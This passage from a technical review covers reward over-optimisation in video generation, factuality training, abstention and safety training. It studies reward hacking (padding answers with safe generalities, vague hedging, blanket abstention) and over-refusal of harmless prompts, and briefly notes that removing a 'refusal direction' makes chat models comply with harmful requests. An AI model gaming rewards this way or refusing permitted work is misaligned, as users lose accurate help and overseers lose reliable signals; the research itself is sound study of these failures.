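Li and colleagues also kept the reward model unchanged and added a separate term for how closely the edit's motion matched the source's. This reduced the capture rate only from 51% to 31%. Matching the source was still a better goal than maximising motion. On VE-Bench, human ratings correlated at 0.40 with the match to the source's motion, but at −0.09 with the amount of motion. A text-to-video generator has no source clip to match, so its developers can't use this measure directly.

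### Drift outside the reward model's training data

A reward model can also be useful at first and become misleading as the generator changes. Su, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CORE* with a latent reward model, which scores the compressed, partly noisy data inside a video generator. This takes less compute than scoring finished videos, because the generator doesn't have to decode each clip into pixels. They trained the reward model on preference pairs, froze it, and used it to fine-tune the small version of Wan2.1, with an SFT term to keep the output close to real video.

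Over 1,000 steps, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while dynamic degree fell from 68.1 to 27.8, or from 49 moving clips to 20 in a test set of 72. Imaging quality also fell, from 67.9 to 64.2, so the loss of motion didn't make the pictures cleaner. Without the SFT term, the videos began to blur after about 15 steps and collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues attribute this to drift, in which the generator moves outside the range of clips that the reward model was trained to score. After the 1,000 steps, generated clips scored 0.78 on average, compared with 0.54 for real ones. The generated clips' features had also bunched together, with the typical distance between neighbours falling from 1.16 to 0.74 times the distance for real clips. The generator had moved into a narrow region where the frozen reward model gave high scores to poor videos.

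The usual way of training reward models may make such regions more likely. The Bradley-Terry loss requires the winner to score above the loser, but it doesn't limit how far one good clip can score above another. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoliReward* that this leaves spikes in the scores, which the generator can exploit. They added pairs of acceptable clips labelled as ties, so that training penalised large gaps between their scores. A generator trained on this reward scored 0.90 on a test of how realistic its people looked, compared with 0.87 without the ties. VideoReward's motion-quality score also improved, but that score can rise when motion disappears, so the effect on the amount of motion is unclear.

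Similar declines occur with rewards that score finished videos. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), fine-tuning Wan2.1 on VideoReward improved its overall score on the VBench-2.0 test suite until about step 500, after which the score declined. The paper's own method, which uses a frozen vision-language model to answer several questions about each video, lasted longer but also collapsed after about 3,000 steps. Stopping early can therefore help if developers choose the stopping point with a measure other than the reward.

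Drift explains why a reward stops tracking quality, but not why Su and colleagues' generator shifted towards less motion in particular. Their preference pairs may explain that shift. The pairs came from VideoDPO, which lowered VideoCrafter2's dynamic degree by about 10 points in Yang and colleagues' comparison. The reward model may have learned a mild preference for calm clips that became much stronger outside its training data.

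### Training the reward alongside the generator

CoRe, the method that Su and colleagues propose, keeps retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips. For each prompt, it compares a generated clip with a preferred real clip and a low-quality real clip, such as a static or unstable one. The reward model minimises

L_R = softplus(ℓ_gen − ℓ_good) + 0.5 · softplus(ℓ_bad − ℓ_good),

where ℓ is a clip's raw score and softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z). Each term is a Bradley-Terry loss. The first teaches the model to score the good real clip above the generated one, and the second to score it above the bad real one. With only the first term, the model could succeed by recognising traces of artificial video, and a static clip could score well if it looked real enough.

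Retraining the reward did not by itself prevent collapse. In an early version, the generator was trained to reach a fixed score of 0.9. Dynamic degree rose to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate, then fell to 17 by step 450 in the faster run and to 19 by step 750 in the slower one, while the scores for consistency between frames improved. The reward model barely distinguished real clips from generated ones, scoring both at about 0.55, so the generator never reached 0.9 and the reward kept pushing it to change at every step.

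CoRe replaces the fixed target with the score of the good real clip for the same prompt. The generator's reward loss is

max(0, ℓ_good − ℓ_gen),

which is zero once the generated clip scores at least as high as the real one. This happened on 44% of steps. CoRe also adds a feature anchor, which pulls the generated clip's features towards those of the real clip, and it keeps the SFT term. Su and colleagues compared these changes from a shared starting checkpoint:

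| Generator objective | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, for reference | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| Fixed target | 56.9 | 64.1 | 96.7 |
| Real clip's score as target | 69.4 | 65.9 | 95.9 |
| Real clip's score and feature anchor | 81.9 to 84.7 | 61.2 to 61.5 | 91.2 to 91.4 |

The ranges in the last row cover two strengths of the feature anchor. The full method scores somewhat better in the paper's main comparison, with 86.7 for dynamic degree, 64.4 for imaging quality and 92.9 for subject consistency.

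Changing the target was enough to keep motion at its original level. Adding the feature anchor raised motion well above that level but lowered imaging quality and consistency. Su and colleagues suggest that the anchor makes the generator copy the camera and object movement of the real clip. Some of the drop in consistency is expected with more motion, but imaging quality also fell in static videos.

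No run left out the low-quality real clips, so their contribution is unknown. Choosing them by a motion score may not be enough. Su and colleagues continued training the fixed-target version from step 300 with two sets of pairs. After 100 more steps, dynamic degree was 77.8 with the VideoDPO pairs but 47.2 with pairs chosen for motion using VisionReward. VisionReward's fitted weights can penalize movement, so some of the clips labeled bad may have had more motion than the good ones. Developers can check for this before training by comparing the optical flow of the good and bad clips.

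## Factuality training that yields shorter and vaguer answers

Text has an advantage over video because evaluators can check an answer claim by claim against outside evidence. "Marie Curie, a native of Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" contains one claim about her birthplace and another about her prizes. VeriScore automates this procedure and extracts only claims that a Google search could verify.

These checks are enough to calculate precision. Measuring completeness also requires a list of what the answer should have contained, and most open questions don't come with one. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, substitute the median number of supported claims in various models' answers to similar questions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider such targets too arbitrary and count correct claims instead. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares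 a checklist of facts for each question before training, which can reveal omissions but takes more work. A system that rewards precision alone is the simplest to build, but it doesn't penalise a model for leaving things out.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions. The SFT stage reduced the number of correct claims, and they then tried both DPO and GRPO.

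For DPO, they sampled ten answers per question and chose the pair with the largest gap in precision. The gap had to exceed 0.1, and the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, l_w and l_l, had to satisfy

|1 − l_w/l_l| ≤ 0.1.

Without this limit, the more precise answer would often be the shorter one, and DPO would train the model to write less. About 3,700 pairs met both conditions.

The average number of correct claims rose from 17.5 after SFT to 25.7 after DPO, slightly above the original model's 23.5. Precision after DPO was 67.8%, compared with 45.0% for the original model. But a GPT-4o judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The two answers in a training pair can be equally long but differ in relevance and clarity, so matching them on length doesn't protect those qualities.

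For GRPO, the reward was

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W,

where F is the number of correct claims and T the total. W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The logarithm makes each additional correct claim worth less than the one before. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested different weights on six sets of questions:

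| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Correct claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
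| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

According to the paper, training for factuality alone can produce much shorter answers. In the precision-only run, answers did not become much shorter, but the win rate fell. Adding a small bonus for detail produced the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate.

In an early experiment, for example, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Each of those facts raised both the precision term and the detail bonus, though none of them was about Wildes.

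The main model, which has no detail bonus, had precision 23.1 points higher than the original model's and gave 23% more correct claims without a loss in win rate. The extra claims came mostly from the harder questions. The average number of correct claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-verified prompts, but only from 36.8 to 37.2 on LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs.

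With λ = 0.1, the model gave 88% more correct claims than the original, but its win rate fell to 45.7%. The reward formula helps explain why the relevance term didn't prevent this drop. Going from the main model's 29.0 correct claims to 44.2 adds about 0.041 to the reward, while the drop in win rate from 54.4% to 45.7% lowers the reward by only about 0.009. This comparison is rough because the training judge was Llama-3.1-8B, not GPT-4o.

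The detail bonus also makes it worth including claims that are less certain. For an answer with 30 correct claims out of 40, adding one more raises the expected precision term only if that claim is at least 73% likely to be correct. With the bonus at λ = 0.1, this threshold falls to 65%, which is consistent with the rise in unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0.

No humans checked these answers, and an optimised model might exploit an automatic judge's biases. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reduced this risk by using different versions of VeriScore and different relevance judges for training and testing.

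### True claims that tell the reader less

A model can also become vaguer without making fewer claims. "Curie was born in 1867" and "Curie was born in the nineteenth century" each contain one correct claim, so both get the same scores for precision and detail level. The vaguer form is less likely to be wrong when the model's estimate of the year is uncertain.

Chen, Asai and colleagues found signs of this when they trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but the model's score on AlpacaEval, a general test of answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. In their examples, the model tended to give broad, obviously true statements instead of informative details. Their all-or-nothing reward reduced false claims further, to 37.5%, and left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged at 53.9.

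The difference makes sense because a model can raise a precision-based reward without fixing its errors. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are correct, adding ten safe generalities raises precision from 80% to 90%. An all-or-nothing reward stays at zero until the two errors are gone, which protects against padding but encourages the model to delete uncertain claims.

A later comparison by Luo and colleagues found much weaker effects from both kinds of reward. With Qwen3-8B, a reward combining precision, detail and relevance barely changed precision, from 60.2% before training to 60.3% after. The all-or-nothing reward raised precision to 62.7% but lowered it on biographies, from 30.7% to 29.6%. Chen, Asai and colleagues had reported a large improvement on biographies with the same model and a similar reward. The two teams used different training questions and probably other different settings,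 so the reward formula alone is a poor predictor of how much a model will improve.

Luo and colleagues train a model to omit or soften doubtful content. They check the claims in each step of the model's reasoning and label the step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer using only the reliable steps, without adding facts. SFT on these examples teaches the model to label its own reasoning and write an answer that follows the labels.

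For Qwen3-8B, this raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. In a second stage, a larger model guided the smaller one's outputs token by token, which raised recall to 76.8% and lowered precision to 69.7%. Across three Qwen models, the final answers became 56 to 63% shorter.

The fall in recall may understate how much correct information the answers lost. Recall stops rising once an answer has K correct claims, so an answer that starts with 2K correct claims could lose half of them without any change in recall. The drop in length, however, overstates the loss, because some of the missing text was false or redundant. Comparing the number of correct claims before and after training would show the loss more clearly.

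Luo and colleagues also changed the reliability labels at random. Marking unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter. Labeling errors could therefore make the model leave out things it could have stated correctly.

### The confidence needed to answer

For a short factual question, the model often has to choose between giving one answer and abstaining. Suppose its answer has probability p of being correct. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so answering has an expected reward of p and abstaining earns 0. Guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above zero.

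If a wrong answer instead costs k and an abstention still earns 0, the expected reward for answering is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k.

This is positive when p > k/(1 + k), so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident when k = 1, 75% when k = 3, and 90% when k = 9.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that binary grading is a major reason models still guess after fine-tuning. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit, but under its scoring guide an abstention could still score lower than a mediocre answer with false claims. Developers who choose models by these scores have a reason to prefer models that guess.

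In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested this with 4,326 factual questions. They had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. The reported scores imply these percentages:

| Model | Correct, normal | Correct, with check | Wrong, normal | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
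| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, but it also reduced wrong answers. Gemini's correct answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19, so the check was worthwhile for Gemini if a wrong answer did more than about half as much harm as a correct answer did good. The threshold was lower for the other three models.

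Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess in a quiz and be more careful when errors are heavily penalized. The models abstained more when the question described a higher penalty, but they were still overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

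### Training models to say "I don't know"

Developers can use similar scoring rules as training rewards. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives 1, 0.1 and 0. If the rewards for these outcomes are c, a and w, answering pays when

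p > (a − w)/(c − w).

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | Above 0% |
| *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is a defect-only reward, so only the KL penalty and the model's existing tendencies keep it answering. In practice, the model abstained selectively. On PopQA, a set of short questions, Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose from about 8% to 55%. Wrong answers fell from 71% to 27%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. If the model had abstained at random, correct answers would have fallen to about 10%.

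Wei and colleagues trained their models on questions from a benchmark called CRAG and tested them on four benchmarks. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it also received retrieved documents:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| *TruthRL* | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

TruthRL's reward and the binary reward both increased correct answers, but the binary reward almost eliminated abstention. TruthRL's share of correct answers was 7.8 points lower than the binary reward's, and its share of wrong answers was 28.9 points lower. Without the documents, TruthRL gave correct answers 31.0% of the time, close to the original model's 32.1%. Wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, so most of the new abstentions replaced errors.

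The team also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG with retrieved documents, rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 gave abstention rates of 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7%. Raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 lowered the share of correct answers by 6.1 points and the share of wrong ones by 3.6 points. About 63% of the answers replaced by abstentions were therefore correct, which fits the change in threshold from 50% to 75%.

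Wei and colleagues favour a reward of 0 for abstaining, partly because their main score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. If the evaluation gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher (51.6 versus 49.2). The best training reward depends on how much an avoided error is worth to the user. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention reduced errors without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

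SFT can teach a model to abstain much less selectively. Wei and colleagues used a method called R-Tuning as a comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unlike the training questions, the resulting model abstained on 91.3% of problems, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. When it did answer, it was right only about 27% of the time. TruthRL abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

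### How abstention spreads to easier questions

The rewards in TruthRL are the same as those with which Gao and colleagues' Llama model learned to abstain on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a theory of when this happens. They represent the choice to answer by a score v, so that the model answers with probability σ(v). If the answer has a probability q of being correct, and v₀ is the original score, the training signal for v is

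σ′(v) · [(1 + k)q − k − β(v − v₀)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering. The last is the pull of the KL penalty back towards the original model. Both are multiplied by σ′(v), the slope of the sigmoid, which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The KL penalty therefore does little to restore answering once the model has nearly stopped.

If every question had its own v, this would mostly slow training down. With a small β, questions worth answering would still end up with a positive v and the rest with a negative one. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so if most answers lose reward, training lowers its general tendency to answer, even on easy questions. Once the model rarely answers, it gets little training signal that would help it recover.

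The average reward can hide the problem. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 30% right, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each error. Its average reward is −0.4, which rises to 0 if it stops answering altogether. A developer watching only this number would see steady improvement as the model answered fewer questions.

GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty k that the developer chose for wrong answers. When answers are rare, a group of G samples usually contains at most one. That answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, regardless of k. The threshold for answering therefore becomes a 50% chance of being correct. With k = 4.5, the intended threshold is 82%, so training encourages the model to answer questions between 50% and 82% that the developer wanted it to skip.

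Within ten training steps, this kind of reward made language models in Che and colleagues' experiments stop answering questions they could still solve. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not recover, but a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later did.

According to the theory, collapse can happen only if answering every question would lose reward on average. That may help explain TruthRL's success with retrieved documents, since the original Llama model got 48.8% of the CRAG questions right and 43.5% wrong. But Qwen2.5-7B without documents started with more wrong answers than right ones and still avoided collapse, so meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collapse.

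Che and colleagues suggest making the model always answer and report its confidence c. Training rewards correct answers and also scores the report by

1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best report is the true probability of being correct. If that is 60%, reporting 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, compared with 0.40 for reporting 0 and 0.60 for reporting 1. After training, the developer hides answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. The model still practises every question, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining. In their experiments, this increased the number of questions answered, accuracy and calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy.

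*TIAR* (2026) instead bases the reward for abstaining on how often the model answers each question correctly. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. A correct answer still earns +1 and a wrong one −1, so answering and abstaining still have equal expected rewards at a 50% success rate, but the difference between them at any other rate doubles. This discourages abstaining on easy questions more strongly without requiring a separate confidence report.

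### Hedged answers

A model can also do less by hedging, which is milder than abstaining. A model that writes "The bridge may have opened in 1932" still gives the reader a date, but commits to it less firmly than one that writes "The bridge opened in 1932". Hedges are useful only if the hedged claims are wrong more often than the unhedged ones.

Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, of which 80 are correct. If the model adds "possibly" to all of them, the reader can't tell which are doubtful. If it instead hedges only 30, of which 15 are correct, the unhedged claims are 93% accurate and the hedged ones 50%. The answer still contains all 100 claims, but the reader can now see which are more likely to be wrong.

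Factuality rewards can encourage hedging without ensuring that it is selective. Chen, Asai and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward that penalises contradictions with the evidence, and "may have opened in 1932" is harder to contradict than a definite date. After training, their model acknowledged uncertainty about particular people and facts in long answers. It abstained selectively on short questions, but that doesn't show whether it hedged selectively in long answers.

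Luo and colleagues' rewriting instructions also allow GPT-5 to soften doubtful content instead of removing it. Their model became better at predicting which steps in its own reasoning were reliable. This is encouraging evidence about calibration, but it concerns labels in the reasoning, which readers of the final answer don't see. A direct test would compare the accuracy of hedged and unhedged claims before and after training.

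Preference training, by contrast, often discourages hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators tend to prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and that reward models can inherit this preference. Fein and colleagues likewise found that reward models gave lower scores to expressions of doubt even when the answer was wrong. Developers who combine a factuality reward with a general preference reward may therefore see hedging rise or fall for reasons largely unrelated to the model's knowledge.

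### Image captions

Captioning models can reduce false statements by mentioning fewer objects. One common measure of these errors is the share of captions that mention at least one object not in the image. This measure favours shorter captions even if the model is no more accurate about each object.

Completeness is easier to measure in image captions than in open-ended answers, because people can list the main objects in each image beforehand. Suppose training reduces the average caption from ten objects, two of them invented, to five objects, with an average of 0.5 invented. The error rate per object halves, from 20% to 10%, but the number of real objects also falls, from 8 to 4.5. The drop in errors comes partly from naming fewer objects and partly from naming them more accurately.

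## Harmlessness training and needless refusals

If a reward only penalises harm, a refusal gets the highest possible score. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, ran into this problem with an early assistant.

### Evasive answers in early assistants

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. In harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two, so training favoured the other one.

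This procedure rewarded evasive replies even if no crowdworker liked them. "I can't answer that" is hardly ever the more harmful of two replies, so it was usually labeled as the preferred one. Because the workers kept picking the more harmful reply, the conversations became more harmful as they went on. The model therefore learned what to avoid but little about how to answer a harmful request well.

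Early in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also lists overcautious replies among the usual results of over-optimising a reward model.

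In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's next attempt, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels. They had a model criticise and revise its own harmful replies according to a short list of written principles, then fine-tuned it on the revisions. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the revised reply explained that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies using the principles, and the researchers used these comparisons to train the reward model for harmlessness. They still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

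The resulting assistant was less harmful than the earlier ones at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. Part of its lead came from a change in how the models were judged, since the crowdworkers comparing them were instructed to prefer the less evasive reply when both were equally harmless. The project dealt mainly with replies to harmful requests, but an assistant that refuses a harmless request still fails the user, even if it politely explains why.

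In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues added harmful prompts with safe replies to ordinary instruction data. A few hundred of these examples made the models much safer, but with too many, the models began to refuse harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones.

### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of training on three open models, using 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful prompts. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to eliminate jobs at a company, rose above 20%.

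Lu and colleagues explain the spread through learning dynamics, the study of how training on one example changes a model's output on another. After a small training step on prompt x with reply y, the log probabilities for another prompt x′ change by about

Δ log π(y|x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y).

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw output scores on the training example x. K measures how much a parameter change that alters the scores for x also alters those for x′. A converts the change in scores into a change in log probabilities. If K is large, teaching the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′.

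Suppose, using invented numbers, that training raises the log odds of refusing harmful prompts from −4 to +4, which raises the probability of refusal from 2% to 98%. A harmless prompt that resembles them also starts at −4, but its log odds rise by 0.6 for every unit that theirs rise. Its log odds therefore reach 0.8, which gives a 69% probability of refusal. If they rose by only 0.3 per unit, the probability would reach 17%. Ordinary examples in the training data counteract this increase, but they have little effect on the harmless prompt if they are very different from it.

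Lu and colleagues estimated K for small samples of prompts and found that the similarity between harmful prompts and their lookalikes stayed high throughout training. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore did little to separate the two groups.

Training can raise the probability of refusal even on unrelated prompts. Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability of a fixed list of refusal phrases as they trained the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. For a prompt asking what happens when a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. That figure comes from a single prompt, but refusal probability also rose across 300 ordinary prompts. A test that always picks the most probable next token could miss such a change completely, but a chatbot that samples its replies might refuse the hurricane question about one time in ten.

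Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain how refusal can spread even when every training label is correct. They define the refusal margin for a lookalike prompt as

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer).

A small training step on harmful examples changes it by about

Δm ≈ η⟨g_refuse − g_answer, ḡ⟩,

where ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The other two gradients come from training the model to refuse the lookalike prompt and to answer it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the harmful examples' gradients were more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer, so learning to refuse harmful prompts tended to raise the margin. They were also very similar to one another, which let their effects accumulate. Chen, Hao and colleagues attribute part of this to how repetitive refusals are.

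### The stock refusal sentence

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the effect of this repetition directly. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful prompts. The prompts stayed the same in every run, while the replies to the harmful ones changed. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training reply to harmful prompts | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
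|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

The model trained on a stock refusal followed by reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions for blowing up the balloon and still warned against blowing up a house.

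A stock refusal fits any harmful prompt, so the model can learn when to produce it from words such as "blow up". To explain why counterfeiting money is wrong, it has to use more of the request. The gain came with slightly more compliance on one of the two sets of harmful prompts, but on four sets of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), the average success rate was 20% with reasons only and 21% with the stock refusal included.

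### Refusal triggers

Harmful prompts also contain plenty of harmless wording. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) isolated this wording by having GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally and securely. They call these harmless remainders refusal triggers. They then reworded each trigger at three levels, each further from the original.

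Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the triggers and 2% of the loosest rewordings. Afterwards, it refused 71% of the triggers, 71% and 64% of the closest rewordings, and 45% of the loosest. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern with ordinary user questions. The questions it refused had internal representations closer to those of the triggers than the questions it answered did.

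The model is therefore more likely to refuse harmless prompts that are closer to the triggers, but distance explains only part of the problem. It refused even the loosest rewordings more than 20 times as often as before. In another run, with about 22,000 ordinary examples in the training mix, it refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. This failure is much more severe than those Lu and colleagues found, so the exact rates depend heavily on the training setup.

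### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a simple way to switch refusal on and off. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer, for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a refusal direction v:

v = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

Removing the component of each activation that lies along v made chat models comply with harmful requests. Adding v made them refuse harmless ones.

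Later work complicated this account. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that can control refusal. That year, Zhao, Huang and colleagues also found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model could therefore recognise a request as harmless and still refuse it.

Chen, Hao and colleagues' results are compatible with this. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts and their lookalikes were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped increasingly in later layers. But they judged this from two-dimensional plots, so the groups may remain separate in dimensions the plots leave out.

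Editing activations can reduce needless refusals, but the results are uneven. Lu and colleagues tested Surgical, a method that removes a direction associated with false refusals. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised compliance on XSTest's harmless prompts from 66% to 93%, while safety fell only from 95% to 93%. But an automatic judge preferred the edited model's general answers to the unedited model's just 36% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, it lowered XSTest compliance from 79% to 72%. Lu and colleagues were comparing Surgical with their own method, and it might have done better with better tuning.

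### When refusing earns more than answering

In the experiments above, refusal spread because training examples resembled one another. A reward can also encourage refusal by scoring it higher than answering. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* with Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. They used GRPO with a KL penalty on questions about images, sorted into benign, risky and ambiguous. Their first reward gave points for the right decision without checking the content of the answer. The second changed those points, halved them, and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer.

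| Input | First reward, refuse | First reward, answer | Second reward, refuse | Second reward, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

The payoffs for the second reward are shown before halving.

On ambiguous inputs, the first reward gives 1.5 points more for refusing, whatever the image shows. It also favours refusal on clear inputs if the model can't tell the two kinds apart. Suppose an input is risky with probability p and otherwise benign. Refusing then scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering scores the negative of that, so refusing scores higher when p is above one third. A length penalty of 0.01 per word lowers this threshold to about 23% if an answer is 90 words longer than a refusal.

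The training set without ambiguous inputs had 415 benign examples and 234 risky ones (36%). Ignoring the length penalty, a model that refused everything would get an average reward of +0.12, compared with −0.12 for one that answered everything. In the set with ambiguous inputs, the averages would be +0.72 for refusing everything and about zero for answering everything. A model that made the rewarded choice every time would average about 2 in either set, so refusing everything is far from optimal, but it is a better starting point than answering everything for a model that can't yet judge the images.

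Yao and colleagues had a larger model judge whether each response was a case of reward hacking, such as a needless refusal or a generic reply that ignored the question. With the first reward, the rate for the 2-billion-parameter model was 42.6% on clear inputs and 48.1% with ambiguous ones included. The second reward lowered these rates to 25.5% and 30.6%. Since it both changed the payoffs and added the reference answer, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

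The rate was high on clear inputs too, so the payoff for ambiguous inputs can't be the whole cause. Larger models did better, as one would expect if they could better tell risky images from benign ones. The 32-billion-parameter model had a rate of 18.3% with the first reward and 11.9% with the second. But with the first reward, its responses to clear inputs still scored below those of the model before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons.

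### Remedies with safety and refusals side by side

Over-refusal usually grows as safety training gets stronger, but the increase can be small. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that spreads safety training more widely across a model. The method increased over-refusal slightly in Gemma-2-2B and left it unchanged or slightly lower in the other models tested.

Other methods aim to reduce needless refusals directly. In the table below, each "before" figure comes from a more ordinary form of safety training on the same model. The tests and judges differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the methods.

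| Change to training | Model | Harmless prompts answered, before and after | Harmful prompts handled safely, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive stage (Lu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 59% → 85% (OR-Bench) | 93% → 91% |
| Gradient projection and contrastive loss (Chen, Hao and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66% → 77% (OR-Bench, hard subset) | 96% → 96% |
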